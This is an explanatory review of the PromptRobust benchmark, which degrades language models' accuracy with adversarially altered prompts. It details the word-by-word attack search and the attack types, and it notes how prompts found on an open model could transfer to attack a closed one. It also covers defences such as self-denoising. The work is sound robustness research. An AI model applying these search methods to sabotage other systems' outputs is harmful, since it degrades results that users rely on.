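# PromptRobust: Kaijie Zhu and colleagues' study of how language models handle altered prompts

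## What the study asked and how it altered the prompts

PromptRobust is a benchmark that measures how much accuracy a large language model loses when someone alters the wording of its instructions. A large language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in text and returns text. Much of what people give it combines an instruction (the prompt) with material to apply it to (the sample), such as a film review to classify or a maths problem to solve. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the prompts and left the samples unchanged. They misspelled words, swapped in synonyms, added irrelevant text or rephrased the whole instruction.

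Earlier tests of this kind had mostly altered the samples. AdvGLUE and ANLI, two public datasets, consist of samples that researchers designed to make a model fail, but a bad sample affects only one answer. A prompt can do more damage because people reuse it. If a developer gives a model the same instruction with each of a thousand maths problems, wording that the model handles badly can spoil answers across the whole set. Some requests, such as "Please write a story about country love", consist only of an instruction, so a test that alters only samples cannot cover them.

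Kaijie Zhu did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, with ten co-authors from Microsoft and from institutions in China and the United States. They posted the first version on 7 June 2023 under the title *PromptBench*, with 4,032 altered prompts. By October 2023 their models included Llama 2 and GPT-4, and the number of altered prompts had risen to 4,788, where it has stayed. They renamed the study *PromptRobust* in the revision of 16 July 2024, and PromptBench is now the name of a software library for evaluating language models. The study was published in the proceedings of an ACM workshop in November 2024 (pages 57 to 68).

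### The definition of a prompt attack

Zhu and colleagues write an input to a model as [P, x], where P is the prompt, x is the sample and the brackets mean that one follows the other. When the prompt comes with worked examples, E, the input becomes [P, E, x]. A prompt attack is a search for the change to P that does the most harm over a whole dataset:

max over δ in C of: Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ), summed over every pair (x, y) in D

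Here D is the dataset of samples x, each with its correct answer y. The model is f, so f([P + δ, x]) is its response to one sample when the prompt carries the alteration δ. L is a loss function, whose value grows as the response gets further from the correct answer. C is the set of allowed alterations. Without this restriction, replacing the instruction with gibberish would trivially solve the problem.

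Because the formula sums over D, a single δ has to do damage across the whole of D, whereas an attack on a sample can tailor its alteration to that one sample. (The June 2023 version uses an average instead of a sum, which gives the same δ.) Zhu and colleagues point to two precedents: the universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern of noise that makes an image classifier misread most of the pictures it is added to, and the universal adversarial trigger, a short phrase that does much the same for text.

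Zhu and colleagues call any prompt altered this way an adversarial prompt, whether it imitates a careless user or an attacker, and they admit that this is "a slight abuse of terminology". They distinguish their subject from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input to make it do something unintended. PromptRobust keeps the task the same and tests only whether the model still does it well.

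### Seven ways to alter one instruction

PromptRobust illustrates its attacks with a single prompt, which each attack changes differently. The prompt reads "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", followed by a slot for the kind of problem.

| Level | Attack | Method | Effect on the maths prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Adds, deletes, repeats, replaces or reorders letters | "instructor" becomes "instructorr", "answer" becomes "answers" |
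| Character | DeepWordBug | The same kinds of edit, under a different limit | "iestructor", "answex" |
| Word | TextFooler | Replaces words with near-synonyms | "instructor" becomes "prof", "answer" becomes "address" |
| Word | BertAttack | Replaces words with others that fit the context, using the older language model BERT | "answer" becomes "sum" |
| Sentence | CheckList | Appends a random string of ten letters and digits | "KjPJJ2a7RB" at the end |
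| Sentence | StressTest | Appends an empty truism | "and false is not true" at the end |
| Semantic | Translation | Substitutes a paraphrase that has passed through another language | "Compute the result of", then the problem |

The first six adapt methods that other researchers designed for samples and published between 2018 and 2020. Most of the code comes from TextAttack, an open-source collection of such methods. For the semantic level, Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate how people from different countries phrase things. They had GPT-4 turn an English prompt into ten prompts in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean). They then translated the results back into English with Google's translator, which gave sixty paraphrases per dataset.

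These alterations vary in how much they change the prompt. A doubled "r" is a slip anyone might make. "Address" is a synonym of "answer" only in the sense of responding to something, and here it makes the instruction nonsensical. "Sum" is misleading unless the problem is an addition. The paraphrase drops the mathematics instructor, so it is effectively a different prompt for the same task. Zhu and colleagues asked five volunteers whether altered prompts kept their meaning, and the answers matter a good deal for interpreting the scores.

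### How the search works

For the character and word levels, the search goes through the prompt one word at a time.

1. The program deletes a word from the prompt, runs the model over the dataset and notes how far accuracy drops. It does this for each word in turn. The bigger the drop, the more important the word.
2. Starting with the most important word, it generates substitutes: misspellings for TextBugger and DeepWordBug, other words for TextFooler and BertAttack.
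3. It throws out substitutes that break the limits on similarity, runs the model with each of the rest and looks for those that lower the score.
4. It moves on to the next word and repeats the process, until the attack has reached its goal or there are no substitutes left to try.

The search program needs only the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues could attack ChatGPT, whose internals OpenAI does not publish, with the same tools they used on the open models. But finding one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes over the dataset on average, so with 1,000 samples a single altered prompt required roughly 100,000 model responses. They therefore worked with subsets of the data, and cut the larger ones to 200 samples for ChatGPT. GPT-4 was too expensive to attack, so they tested it on the prompts that the search had found for ChatGPT.

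The limits on similarity differ from attack to attack. Three of them use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. An altered prompt must score at least 0.8 for similarity to the original under TextBugger and BertAttack, and at least 0.84 under TextFooler, where each replacement word must also score at least 0.6 against the word it replaces. DeepWordBug has no check on meaning, only a loose cap of 30 single-character edits. The maths prompt is about 85 characters long, so the cap would let the program change more than a third of it.

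The program that alters the prompts may not change certain words, such as "translation" in a translation task or "positive" and "negative" in sentiment classification. A model can hardly be expected to answer with the permitted labels if they are missing from its prompt. The program also leaves any worked examples intact. This affects comparisons between prompts with and without examples, because prompts with examples always keep a clean demonstration of the task, however much the program alters the instruction.

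For the sentence-level and semantic attacks, Zhu and colleagues tried a set of candidates and kept whichever lowered the model's performance most, instead of searching word by word. The candidates were 50 randomly generated strings for CheckList, three phrases for StressTest ("and true is true", "and false is not true", and "and true is true" repeated five times), and sixty paraphrases for the semantic attack.

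### The worst case and the ordinary slip

Zhu and colleagues say their purpose is "not to genuinely attack the models" but to simulate the variation in real prompts. Users mistype, choose odd words and write in different styles, and a model should handle these differences. The June 2023 version already described the attacks as testbeds for mimicking real users' prompts. By October the abstract also made this claim, describing the adversarial prompts as crafted to mimic "plausible user errors like typos or synonyms".

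The procedure selects for changes that do harm. Users do not try fifty endings to a prompt and submit the one that works worst, or find out which word matters most and then misspell it. Measuring how often an ordinary typo does damage would require collecting typos that people actually make and averaging over all of them, including the harmless ones. Because the search discards harmless typos, the measured drop could be large whether one typo in a hundred makes a difference or half of them do.

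Some of the results do not look much like typing errors, either. One DeepWordBug prompt for sentiment analysis begins "Servign as a sentimBnt envaluation model, Qetermine" and misspells seven of its sixteen words. A hurried typist could write "Servign", but "Qetermine" came from a program whose rules allowed the substitution. On a standard English keyboard, "q" is far from "d", and the "e" in "iestructor" is far from the "n" it replaced.

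Zhu and colleagues argue that if a person reading an altered prompt would accept that it means the same as the original, then a user could have written it, however the researchers produced it. They set the similarity limits and ran the check with volunteers for this reason. The argument is a reasonable defence of the modest claim that models handle some prompts badly that people would accept, but it does not support a claim about how common such prompts are.

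One advantage of a worst-case search over a sample of everyday typos is that, if the search finds nothing that hurts a model, ordinary slips of the same kind probably will not hurt it much. A small drop in performance is therefore more informative about everyday use than a large one. However, a search that settles on a change to one word before moving to the next can miss more harmful combinations, so the worst case it finds may not be the worst possible.

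### The tasks, the prompts and the score

The study covers 8 tasks and 13 public datasets. Eight of the datasets come from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

| Task | Datasets, with number of samples used |
|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a film review | SST-2 (872) |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | CoLA (1,000) |
| Spotting duplicate questions or sentences | QQP (1,000), MRPC (408) |
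| Natural language inference (mostly, whether one text follows from another) | MNLI (1,000), QNLI (1,000), RTE (277), WNLI (71) |
| Multiple-choice questions from 57 subject areas | MMLU (564) |
| Answering questions about a passage | SQuAD V2 (200) |
| Translation | UN Multi (99), IWSLT 2017 (100) |
| Maths problems | Mathematics (160) |

The study classified prompts by two distinctions, which gave four types. A task-oriented prompt describes the job directly, such as by telling the model to evaluate the sentiment of a text. A role-oriented prompt gives the model a role, such as a sentiment analysis tool or a mathematics instructor. Either kind can be zero-shot, with no worked examples, or few-shot, which here means three examples drawn at random from the dataset's training portion. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten task-oriented and ten role-oriented prompts for each dataset and made a few-shot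 version of each, forty in all. They attacked only the three of each type that scored best before any alteration. This biases the comparison a little further, because it sets the best clean prompts against the worst altered ones.

Of the nine models they tried, six did well enough on clean prompts to be worth testing further: Google's Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2, the open chat models Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B-chat, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4. The search ran on all but the last. Three prompts of each of four types, under seven attacks, make 84 adversarial prompts per model and dataset, or 5,460 for five models and thirteen datasets. Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on four of the datasets, which takes away 672 and leaves the 4,788 of the abstract. (The footnote with this sum in the October 2023 text has a stray factor of three in the subtraction, but the total is right.)

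To compare results across such different tasks, the authors defined the performance drop rate, or PDR, as the share of the original score that a model loses:

PDR = 1 − (score with the adversarial prompt ÷ score with the clean prompt)

The study scores classification by the number of correct answers. It scores reading comprehension with F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, and translation with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference version.

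If a model classifies 80 out of 100 reviews correctly with the clean prompt and 60 with the altered one, its PDR is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. A weaker model that drops from 40 correct to 20 also loses 20 correct answers, but its PDR is 0.5 because those 20 are half of its original total. If the first model had instead improved to 84, its PDR would have been −0.05. The study's results include some negative values.

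The average performance drop rate (APDR) is the mean of these rates over a set of prompts, models, attacks or datasets. For the two invented models it is 0.375. It would be the same if both models had lost three eighths of their score, or if one had lost nothing and the other three quarters. Zhu and colleagues report a standard deviation beside each average, and in many cases it is larger than the average.

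## How much performance fell, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Changing the words of a prompt lowered the models' scores most. Compared with the unaltered prompts, BertAttack's substitutions lowered scores by an average of 33% and TextFooler's by 31%, while adding an irrelevant ending lowered them by 11% or 12%. The table gives the average performance drop rate (APDR) for each attack, then for each model, with standard deviations in brackets.

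| Attack | Reported average | Flan-UL2 | GPT-4 | Flan-T5-large | ChatGPT | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 0.33 (0.34) | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| TextFooler | 0.31 (0.33) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Translation | 0.22 (0.26) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TextBugger | 0.21 (0.30) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
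| DeepWordBug | 0.17 (0.26) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| CheckList | 0.12 (0.23) | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| StressTest | 0.11 (0.23) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| All attacks | | 0.08 (0.14) | 0.08 (0.21) | 0.13 (0.19) | 0.18 (0.26) | 0.51 (0.39) | 0.69 (0.34) |

Zhu and colleagues report their headline figure, the average loss from word-level attacks, as 39% in the introduction but 33% in the results. The 33% figure matches the BertAttack row. They do not reconcile the two, and an earlier version of the study also has 33% in the introduction.

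The standard deviations are large because the drop varies widely between combinations of prompt, model and dataset. If performance had fallen to zero on a third of the prompts and stayed the same on the rest, the average drop would be 0.33 and the standard deviation about 0.47. BertAttack's standard deviation of 0.34 is closer to 0.47 than to zero, so its average drop is a poor predictor of the drop for any one prompt.

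Some of the variation comes from the datasets. BertAttack cut the score by 52% on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, but by only 10% on translations of United Nations documents. StressTest's truisms lowered scores by 25% on MRPC, a duplicate-sentence dataset, and by 2% on reading comprehension.

Worked examples seemed to help. Prompts with three examples lost 21% of their score on average, compared with 33% or 34% for prompts without any. Whether the prompt described the task or assigned the model a role made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues write that prompts with examples were more robust on every dataset, but their figures show a small exception on WNLI, where prompts that described the task lost 37% with examples and 36% without.

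Few-shot prompts had an advantage because the program never altered their examples. They also had higher clean scores on some tasks, which lowers the PDR even when the loss in points is the same. On maths problems, task-oriented prompts averaged 9.5% correct without examples and 17.8% with them, while the PDR fell from 0.33 to 0.16, so the loss was roughly 3 percentage points in both cases. Reading comprehension is better evidence that examples help, because the clean scores were close, at 80.1 and 82.8, and the PDR still fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

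### Why GPT-4's score is not comparable

GPT-4 and Flan-UL2 share the lowest average performance drop, 0.08, but the study tested them differently. It searched for prompts that lowered Flan-UL2's own performance, but tested GPT-4 only on prompts found for ChatGPT, so GPT-4 may do worse with different wording. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's apparent robustness may partly reflect how poorly such prompts transfer between models.

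In Zhu and colleagues' results, GPT-4 lost 0.24 on film reviews, compared with 0.17 for ChatGPT, and 0.27 on reading comprehension, compared with 0.22. This contradicts their statement that GPT-4 was more robust than ChatGPT on all tasks.

An earlier version of the study has a more worrying result for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues tested it with only TextFooler, on five datasets, because the cost had already exceeded $1,000. GPT-4's score fell by 4% to 7% on three of the datasets, by 63% on maths, and to zero on QNLI. It is unclear whether they ran the search on GPT-4 itself. Either way, the later average of 0.08 is weak evidence that GPT-4 would have withstood a search run directly on it.

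### Low scores before any attack

Zhu and colleagues dropped three models, Dolly-6B, Cerebras-GPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B, because of their poor clean scores. On a dataset of duplicate questions, Flan-T5-large got 86.7% right, Dolly got 0.5%, and the other two got almost none. A PDR is meaningless when the clean score is this close to zero, because the score has almost no room to fall.

Vicuna stayed in the study, although its clean scores were also very low. On film reviews it averaged 21.1%, about the same as Cerebras-GPT (21.3%) and GPT-NeoX (21.5%). Every review is either positive or negative, so random guessing would score about 50%. Vicuna's much lower score suggests that many of its responses contained no usable label, in addition to those that were wrong.

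Even with unaltered prompts, Vicuna did worse than guessing on eight of the nine datasets for which it has scores, including film reviews. It got 12.9% on MNLI, which has three possible labels, and 15.3% on multiple-choice questions with four options. On the ninth dataset, MRPC, it did as well as a coin toss.

Low starting scores matter because the PDR measures the drop as a share of the starting score. On film reviews, Vicuna started at 21.1% accuracy and had a PDR of 0.83, so it lost about 17.5 percentage points. ChatGPT started at 92.9% and had a PDR of 0.17, so it lost about 15.8 points. Judged by PDR, Vicuna looks almost five times as fragile as ChatGPT, but the two lost nearly the same number of correct answers in this calculation.

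The calculation is only illustrative, because the clean averages include prompts that weren't attacked, and the attacked prompts were each model's best. An earlier version of the study reports a clean score of 53.9% for Vicuna on the same reviews, but doesn't specify which prompts that score covers. Starting from 53.9%, a PDR of 0.83 would be a loss of about 45 points.

Weak baselines cannot fully explain Vicuna's fragility. In the same earlier version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues tested an updated release, Vicuna-13B-v1.3, which scored 80.6% on film reviews with clean prompts. Altering the prompts still cut its score by 77% on average, even after they excluded alterations that changed the meaning.

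Still, Vicuna and Llama 2 have a large effect on the averages. The following results, which do not appear in the study, are simple means of the model figures for each attack, with and without these two models.

| Attack | Mean of all six models | Mean without Vicuna and Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| TextFooler | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Translation | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| TextBugger | 0.30 | 0.08 |
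| DeepWordBug | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| CheckList | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| StressTest | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Without Vicuna and Llama 2, misspellings lowered performance by 7% or 8%, about a quarter to a third of the drop across all six models. Word substitutions still lowered it by more than 20%. The evidence that models handle typos badly therefore comes mostly from those two models, whereas word substitution noticeably harmed every model. CheckList had almost no effect on the other four, even though each figure reflects the worst of fifty random strings. This is fairly good evidence that those four could ignore a bit of stray text.

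The averages in the study lie between the two columns, and it is hard to tell how Zhu and colleagues calculated them. Vicuna and Llama 2 have no scores on four of the thirteen datasets, so they should count for less than the other models. But this adjustment lowers BertAttack's average only to 0.39, still above the study's 0.33.

The PDR also caps losses at 1 but sets no limit on gains. In an earlier version of the study, Vicuna-13B-v1.3 got 7% right when asked whether logical expressions were true or false, and 26% right when StressTest added "and true is true" to the prompt. That is a PDR of about −2.7, which in an average would cancel out nearly three prompts that failed completely. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it would be odd to call this an improvement in reasoning.

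Accuracy can also vary widely between clean prompts. Zhu and colleagues gave Falcon-40B, another open model, ten ordinary instructions for classifying film reviews. It scored 90.8% when they told it to determine the overall sentiment of a sentence, and zero when they told it to review a statement and decide whether its sentiment was positive or negative. Switching from the best of these prompts to the worst gives a PDR of 1 without any attack. The ten prompts averaged about 48%, but the attacks started from the best ones. Falcon's PDR under the paraphrase attack was also 1.00, though an attack that picks the worst of sixty paraphrases may find a complete failure simply because the model is erratic.

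### Whether the altered prompts kept their meaning

A lower score counts against a model only if the altered prompt still means the same thing as the original. To check this, Zhu and colleagues showed their five volunteers 100 randomly chosen altered prompts alongside the originals. The volunteers did not judge the sentence-level attacks, which only add text to the original prompt.

Zhu and colleagues report that the raters found at least 85% of the prompts acceptable. According to their chart's caption, this figure is an average over all raters and attacks, so the rate for individual attacks may have been lower.

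The raters rejected one prompt that had originally asked the model to choose between "positive" and "negative" to describe the sentiment of an excerpt. The altered version told it to "pause between" the two "to describe its thoughtful". They accepted a maths prompt in which "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with" had become "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with". That seems generous, because the altered wording is easy to work out with the original in view, but the model never sees the original.

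In an earlier round of ratings, the raters accepted 94% of the paraphrases, 90% of DeepWordBug's prompts and 80% of TextBugger's, but only 55% of BertAttack's and 44% of TextFooler's. These last two, the word-level attacks, did the most damage and were therefore also the most likely to change what the prompt said. Zhu and colleagues say they tuned these attacks' settings to preserve meaning better, and the 85% figure comes from the later check.

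Zhu and colleagues also recalculated the results without the prompts that had lost their meaning. The word-level attacks still reduced performance by 29% (TextFooler) and 31% (BertAttack), apparently only two points less than in the main results. However, the drop for CheckList is 16% in the recalculation and 12% in the main results, although nobody had judged its prompts and the two figures should be identical. The recalculated averages are the same as those in an earlier version of the study, which covered a different set of models.

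The proper comparison is with that version's own main results. Removing the unacceptable prompts lowered TextFooler's average performance drop from 0.33 to 0.29 and BertAttack's from 0.35 to 0.31. This suggests that changes of meaning account for only a little over a tenth of the measured loss, provided that the people who sorted the prompts were strict enough.

Other research gives some reason to doubt that the altered prompts kept their meaning, although it concerns altered samples instead of altered instructions. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. Its authors recommend asking directly whether the meaning is the same, on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepting only alterations that average at least 4. Zhu and colleagues did ask directly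 about meaning, but their raters sorted prompts into acceptable and unacceptable, which left more room for leniency.

It is also difficult to fool a model by changing words while keeping the text natural and its meaning intact. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to make a model misclassify texts by replacing words. They succeeded 86% of the time when they could make any changes, but 49% of the time when they had to preserve sentiment and naturalness. TextFooler had a higher success rate than people under those restrictions. It may be better at finding substitutes, but it may also make changes that a careful person would reject.

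Readers notice such changes. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested attacks based on word substitution. Participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer, and picked out the exact word that had changed 52.4% of the time. This alone is not a serious objection to PromptRobust, because real users also write odd prompts and a good model should cope with them. The more serious problem is that the substitutions changed what people understood the text to mean. If a substitution changes the meaning of an instruction, a model that follows the new wording faithfully will get a low score.

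Scores also fall in some cases where the meaning clearly survives. One prompt told the model to "respond" with one of two labels, and accuracy dropped from 43.7% to 18.3% when the attack changed that word to "responses". The change wouldn't confuse a reader, although the model was already doing worse than random guessing. Flan-T5-large, which had a strong baseline, lost much less accuracy under a far more garbled change. One of its prompts opened with "given the context of this text" and asked it to indicate whether the emotion was positive or negative. BertAttack changed the opening to "give the context of this context", and accuracy went from 95.0% to 92.9%.

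### Altered samples, model size and fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues also combined altered prompts with AdvGLUE's deliberately misleading samples. They report that this made performance even worse, but raised the score in some cases, which they say needs further work.

Larger models did not always handle altered prompts better. Flan-T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), lost less performance on average than ChatGPT, while Vicuna, with 13 billion, lost the most. These models differ in much more than size, so Zhu and colleagues also compared three chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and grammar. The larger versions usually did better with altered prompts, but a smaller one sometimes beat a larger one.

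Zhu and colleagues then compared the chat versions of Llama 2 with the original versions, which had not been fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models generally did better on film reviews with altered prompts. This comparison covers only one dataset, and it has the same weakness as Vicuna's scores, because a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may not reply with a label at all. Even with fine-tuning, Llama 2's chat version lost half its score on average across the main tests.

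## Why prompts failed, whether failures transferred, and what might help

A lower score doesn't explain why a prompt failed, so Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each word of the input influenced the model's answer, and compared the results for clean and adversarial prompts. They used two methods, which they called "attention by gradient" and "attention by deletion".

### Measuring the influence of each word

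The gradient method has four steps.

1. The program runs the model on a prompt and a sample and computes the loss, or how wrong the response is.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for each token. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which a model splits its input.) The gradient is a list of numbers that describes how quickly the loss would change if the model's representation of that token shifted slightly.
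3. It adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a word and takes the length of the resulting vector, which gives one number, g, per word.
4. It rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1: score = (g − smallest g) ÷ (largest g − smallest g).

The cruder deletion method removes one word, runs the model again and records how much the loss changes in either direction. It then rescales the changes in the same way. The two methods gave similar results, so Zhu and colleagues present only the gradient scores.

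The name "attention" is misleading because both methods measure a word's influence on the loss. Neither examines the models' internal attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each token while processing the others. The study's introduction nevertheless describes the analysis as exploring "attention weights".

Because of the rescaling, a word's score also depends on the other words in the input. Suppose "awful" has a g of 5, the highest in the input, and the least influential word has a g of 1. "Awful" then scores 1. If the input also contains a misspelling with a g of 21, the score for "awful" drops to (5 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1), or 0.2, even though its own g hasn't changed. The scores also ignore direction, so a word that pushes the model towards the right answer can score as highly as one that pushes it towards the wrong one.

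### One failure and one improvement

The "Qetermine" prompt is one of the study's main examples. Given the clean version of the prompt, the model correctly classified the review "i had to look away - this was god awful" as negative, but it gave no usable label when DeepWordBug misspelled words in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues quote "None of the above choices" as an example of such a reply. Because the highest scores had moved from "awful" to "Qetermine", they concluded that the typos had diverted the model's attention from the text it was supposed to classify.

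The type of error suggests that the model may instead have failed to process the instruction, whose main verb was misspelled as "Qetermine." A model that had missed "awful" might have called the review positive, but this one chose neither label.

In another example, adding irrelevant text to the end of the prompt corrected a mistake. The model had to judge whether one text followed from another. The first text said that a minnow was swimming right below a duck and had better get away fast, and the second said that the duck had better get away. The second does not follow, because the minnow is the one in danger. The model answered incorrectly with the clean prompt but correctly when StressTest added "and true is true". According to Zhu and colleagues, the addition increased the model's focus on the label "not_entailment", while "minnow" and "duck" kept their influence.

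Zhu and colleagues explain both the harm and the help by a shift of focus. They say that a random string distracted the model from the word "good" in a film review, but that a truism improved its focus. They give no way to predict, before seeing the answer, whether an addition will harm or help. Both results could also be explained by the model being nearly undecided, so that almost any change to the input could have changed its answer.

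The examples are also selected. Zhu and colleagues show four samples that the model got wrong only with the adversarial prompt and two that it got right only with that prompt, but none where the answer stayed the same. If "Qetermine" also drew the highest score in reviews that the model still classified correctly, the shift could not have caused the failure. The scores describe how the input's influence was distributed when the model failed, but they don't establish a cause.

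Stronger evidence would come from changing the suspected mechanism and checking whether the errors change too. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, did this with models that had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They found the 0.5% of neurons (units in the network) that responded most specifically to misspelled definitions, and switched them off. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86% to 73%, but it was 87% when they switched off random neurons instead.

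Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair typos. Tsuji and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, help to repair typos too. These heads drew on the context broadly instead of focusing on specific tokens. The experiment tests a cause directly, but it altered samples and not instructions, so it cannot show what went wrong with "Qetermine".

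### Whether the same prompts harmed other models

To measure transfer, Zhu and colleagues took the prompts that lowered one model's performance the most for each dataset and prompt type, and tested them on another model. The table shows the average PDR for BertAttack, with standard deviations. For comparison, the last row gives the main results, in which the search ran on the tested model itself.

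| Prompts found on | Tested on ChatGPT | Tested on Flan-T5-large | Tested on Flan-UL2 | Tested on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | | 0.05 ± 0.17 | 0.08 ± 0.19 | 0.08 ± 0.88 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.18 ± 0.32 | | 0.11 ± 0.23 | −1.39 ± 5.67 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.15 ± 0.27 | 0.05 ± 0.11 | | −0.70 ± 3.18 |
| Vicuna | 0.06 ± 0.19 | 0.05 ± 0.11 | 0.03 ± 0.12 | |
| The tested model itself | 0.34 ± 0.34 | 0.21 ± 0.24 | 0.16 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.23 |

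Prompts found on Flan-T5-large lowered ChatGPT's score by 18%, about half the drop from prompts found on ChatGPT itself. Prompts found on ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's score by only 5%. The comparison probably makes transfer look stronger than it is, because the transferred prompts were the most damaging ones, while the last row averages over all prompts.

BertAttack's prompts were among those that transferred best. CheckList's random strings that distracted one model had almost no effect on another. Leaving out Vicuna, the average PDR was between −0.01 and 0.01 for every pair of models.

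GPT-4's scores in the main results also test transfer, since its prompts came from ChatGPT. GPT-4 lost 27% under BertAttack, while the largest loss from transferred prompts in the table is 18%, so these prompts may transfer better between models from the same developer.

Vicuna's negative values mostly reflect its weak scores on clean prompts, rather than large improvements. If a model scores 3% with a clean prompt and 30% with an altered one, its PDR is 1 − 30/3, or −9. Averaging that with nine prompts that each lose 20% of their score gives −0.72, so the average of −0.70 for prompts transferred from Flan-UL2 is possible even if most of them did harm. The standard deviation of 3.18 also suggests that a few extreme values dominate.

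In the introduction to the October 2023 version, Zhu and colleagues described "a successful transferability of adversarial prompts from one LLM to another". In the 2024 version, they dropped this phrase and wrote only that they had examined transfer. The results section hardly changed, and both versions describe the effect as marginal and inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues do suggest that someone could attack a closed model such as ChatGPT by searching for adversarial prompts on a small open one such as Flan-T5-large. Their figures support this only weakly, because the best result among the twelve pairs is 0.18, with a standard deviation nearly twice as large.

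Weak transfer is also some evidence that the altered prompts kept enough of their meaning to be usable. A prompt that had become nonsense should confuse every model, yet the prompts that lowered ChatGPT's performance most barely affected Flan-T5-large. However, Flan-T5-large may have recognised these familiar tasks from the labels and samples alone.

### Why there is no list of safe words

Zhu and colleagues also looked for words that make a prompt more robust. They took the adversarial prompts found on Flan-T5-large for two datasets, CoLA (grammar) and MRPC (duplicate sentences). They called a prompt vulnerable if its score dropped by more than 10%, and robust otherwise. For each word, they then computed the share of its occurrences that were in robust prompts:

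robust frequency = occurrences in robust prompts ÷ occurrences in all prompts

On CoLA, "acting", "answering" and "detection" appeared more often in robust prompts, and "analyze", "answer" and "assess" in vulnerable ones. But "answering" is unlikely to protect a prompt while "answer" weakens it. On MRPC, the same words were common in both groups. Zhu and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on how a prompt uses its words, and warned against judging words out of context.

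The sample was also too small to separate a word's effect from that of the rest of the prompt. Each dataset had 84 adversarial prompts for this model, all derived from 12 clean ones. "Acting", for example, is a natural way to open a role-oriented prompt, so its score may reflect the rest of one or two such prompts.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, revisited the question with 132,000 prompt variants. They found that prompts with higher average scores also had scores that varied less when the style changed, and linked this stability to specialist terms and explicit instructions to act. The link to explicit instructions fits poorly with the CoLA result, where "analyze" and "assess" were among the vulnerable words. Part of the link between high scores and stability may also be arithmetical, because scores that are nearly perfect have little room to vary.

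### Proposed defences and later tests

Zhu and colleagues suggested that developers could defend against altered prompts by checking a prompt's spelling, rephrasing it before it reaches the model, or looking through a user's recent queries for signs of an attack. They also suggested training models on low-quality or deliberately altered text, combining the outputs of independently trained models, and finding better ways of fine-tuning. They tested none of these as a defence, though they did compare Llama 2 with and without fine-tuning.

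Checking past queries would only help against an attacker, who sends a model thousands of near-identical queries while searching for a damaging prompt. A provider could notice that pattern, but it wouldn't appear when a user mistypes an instruction once.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested rephrasing most directly, in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. They altered instructions from the PromptBench library with TextFooler and DeepWordBug, and measured the PDR of Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-large on film reviews, grammar and QNLI. In their main method, self-denoising, the model gets a few examples of repaired text and has to restore the instruction before using it.

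| Defence | PDR with TextFooler | PDR with DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.077 |
| Perplexity smoothing: swap in more predictable words | 0.182 | 0.110 |
| Ensembling: majority vote over several rewordings | 0.130 | 0.037 |
| Alignment: train the model to represent altered and clean instructions alike | 0.113 | 0.053 |
| Self-denoising | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Self-denoising, up to five rounds | 0.125 | 0.015 |
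| The same, with a model fine-tuned for the job | 0.072 | 0.030 |

One round of self-denoising removed about four fifths of the damage from misspellings, but only a quarter of the damage from word substitutions. This makes sense because a misspelled word usually still shows what the writer meant, while a wrong synonym may not. The fine-tuned version did much better on substitutions, but its 2,900 training pairs came partly from PromptBench, so it may do worse on unfamiliar alterations.

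None of the methods changed accuracy much on clean instructions, so using them carries little risk. Self-denoising also takes little compute, because a developer can repair an instruction once and reuse it for every sample. Agrawal and colleagues do not describe repeating the search against the defended models, so their results are better evidence about accidental errors than about a determined attacker.

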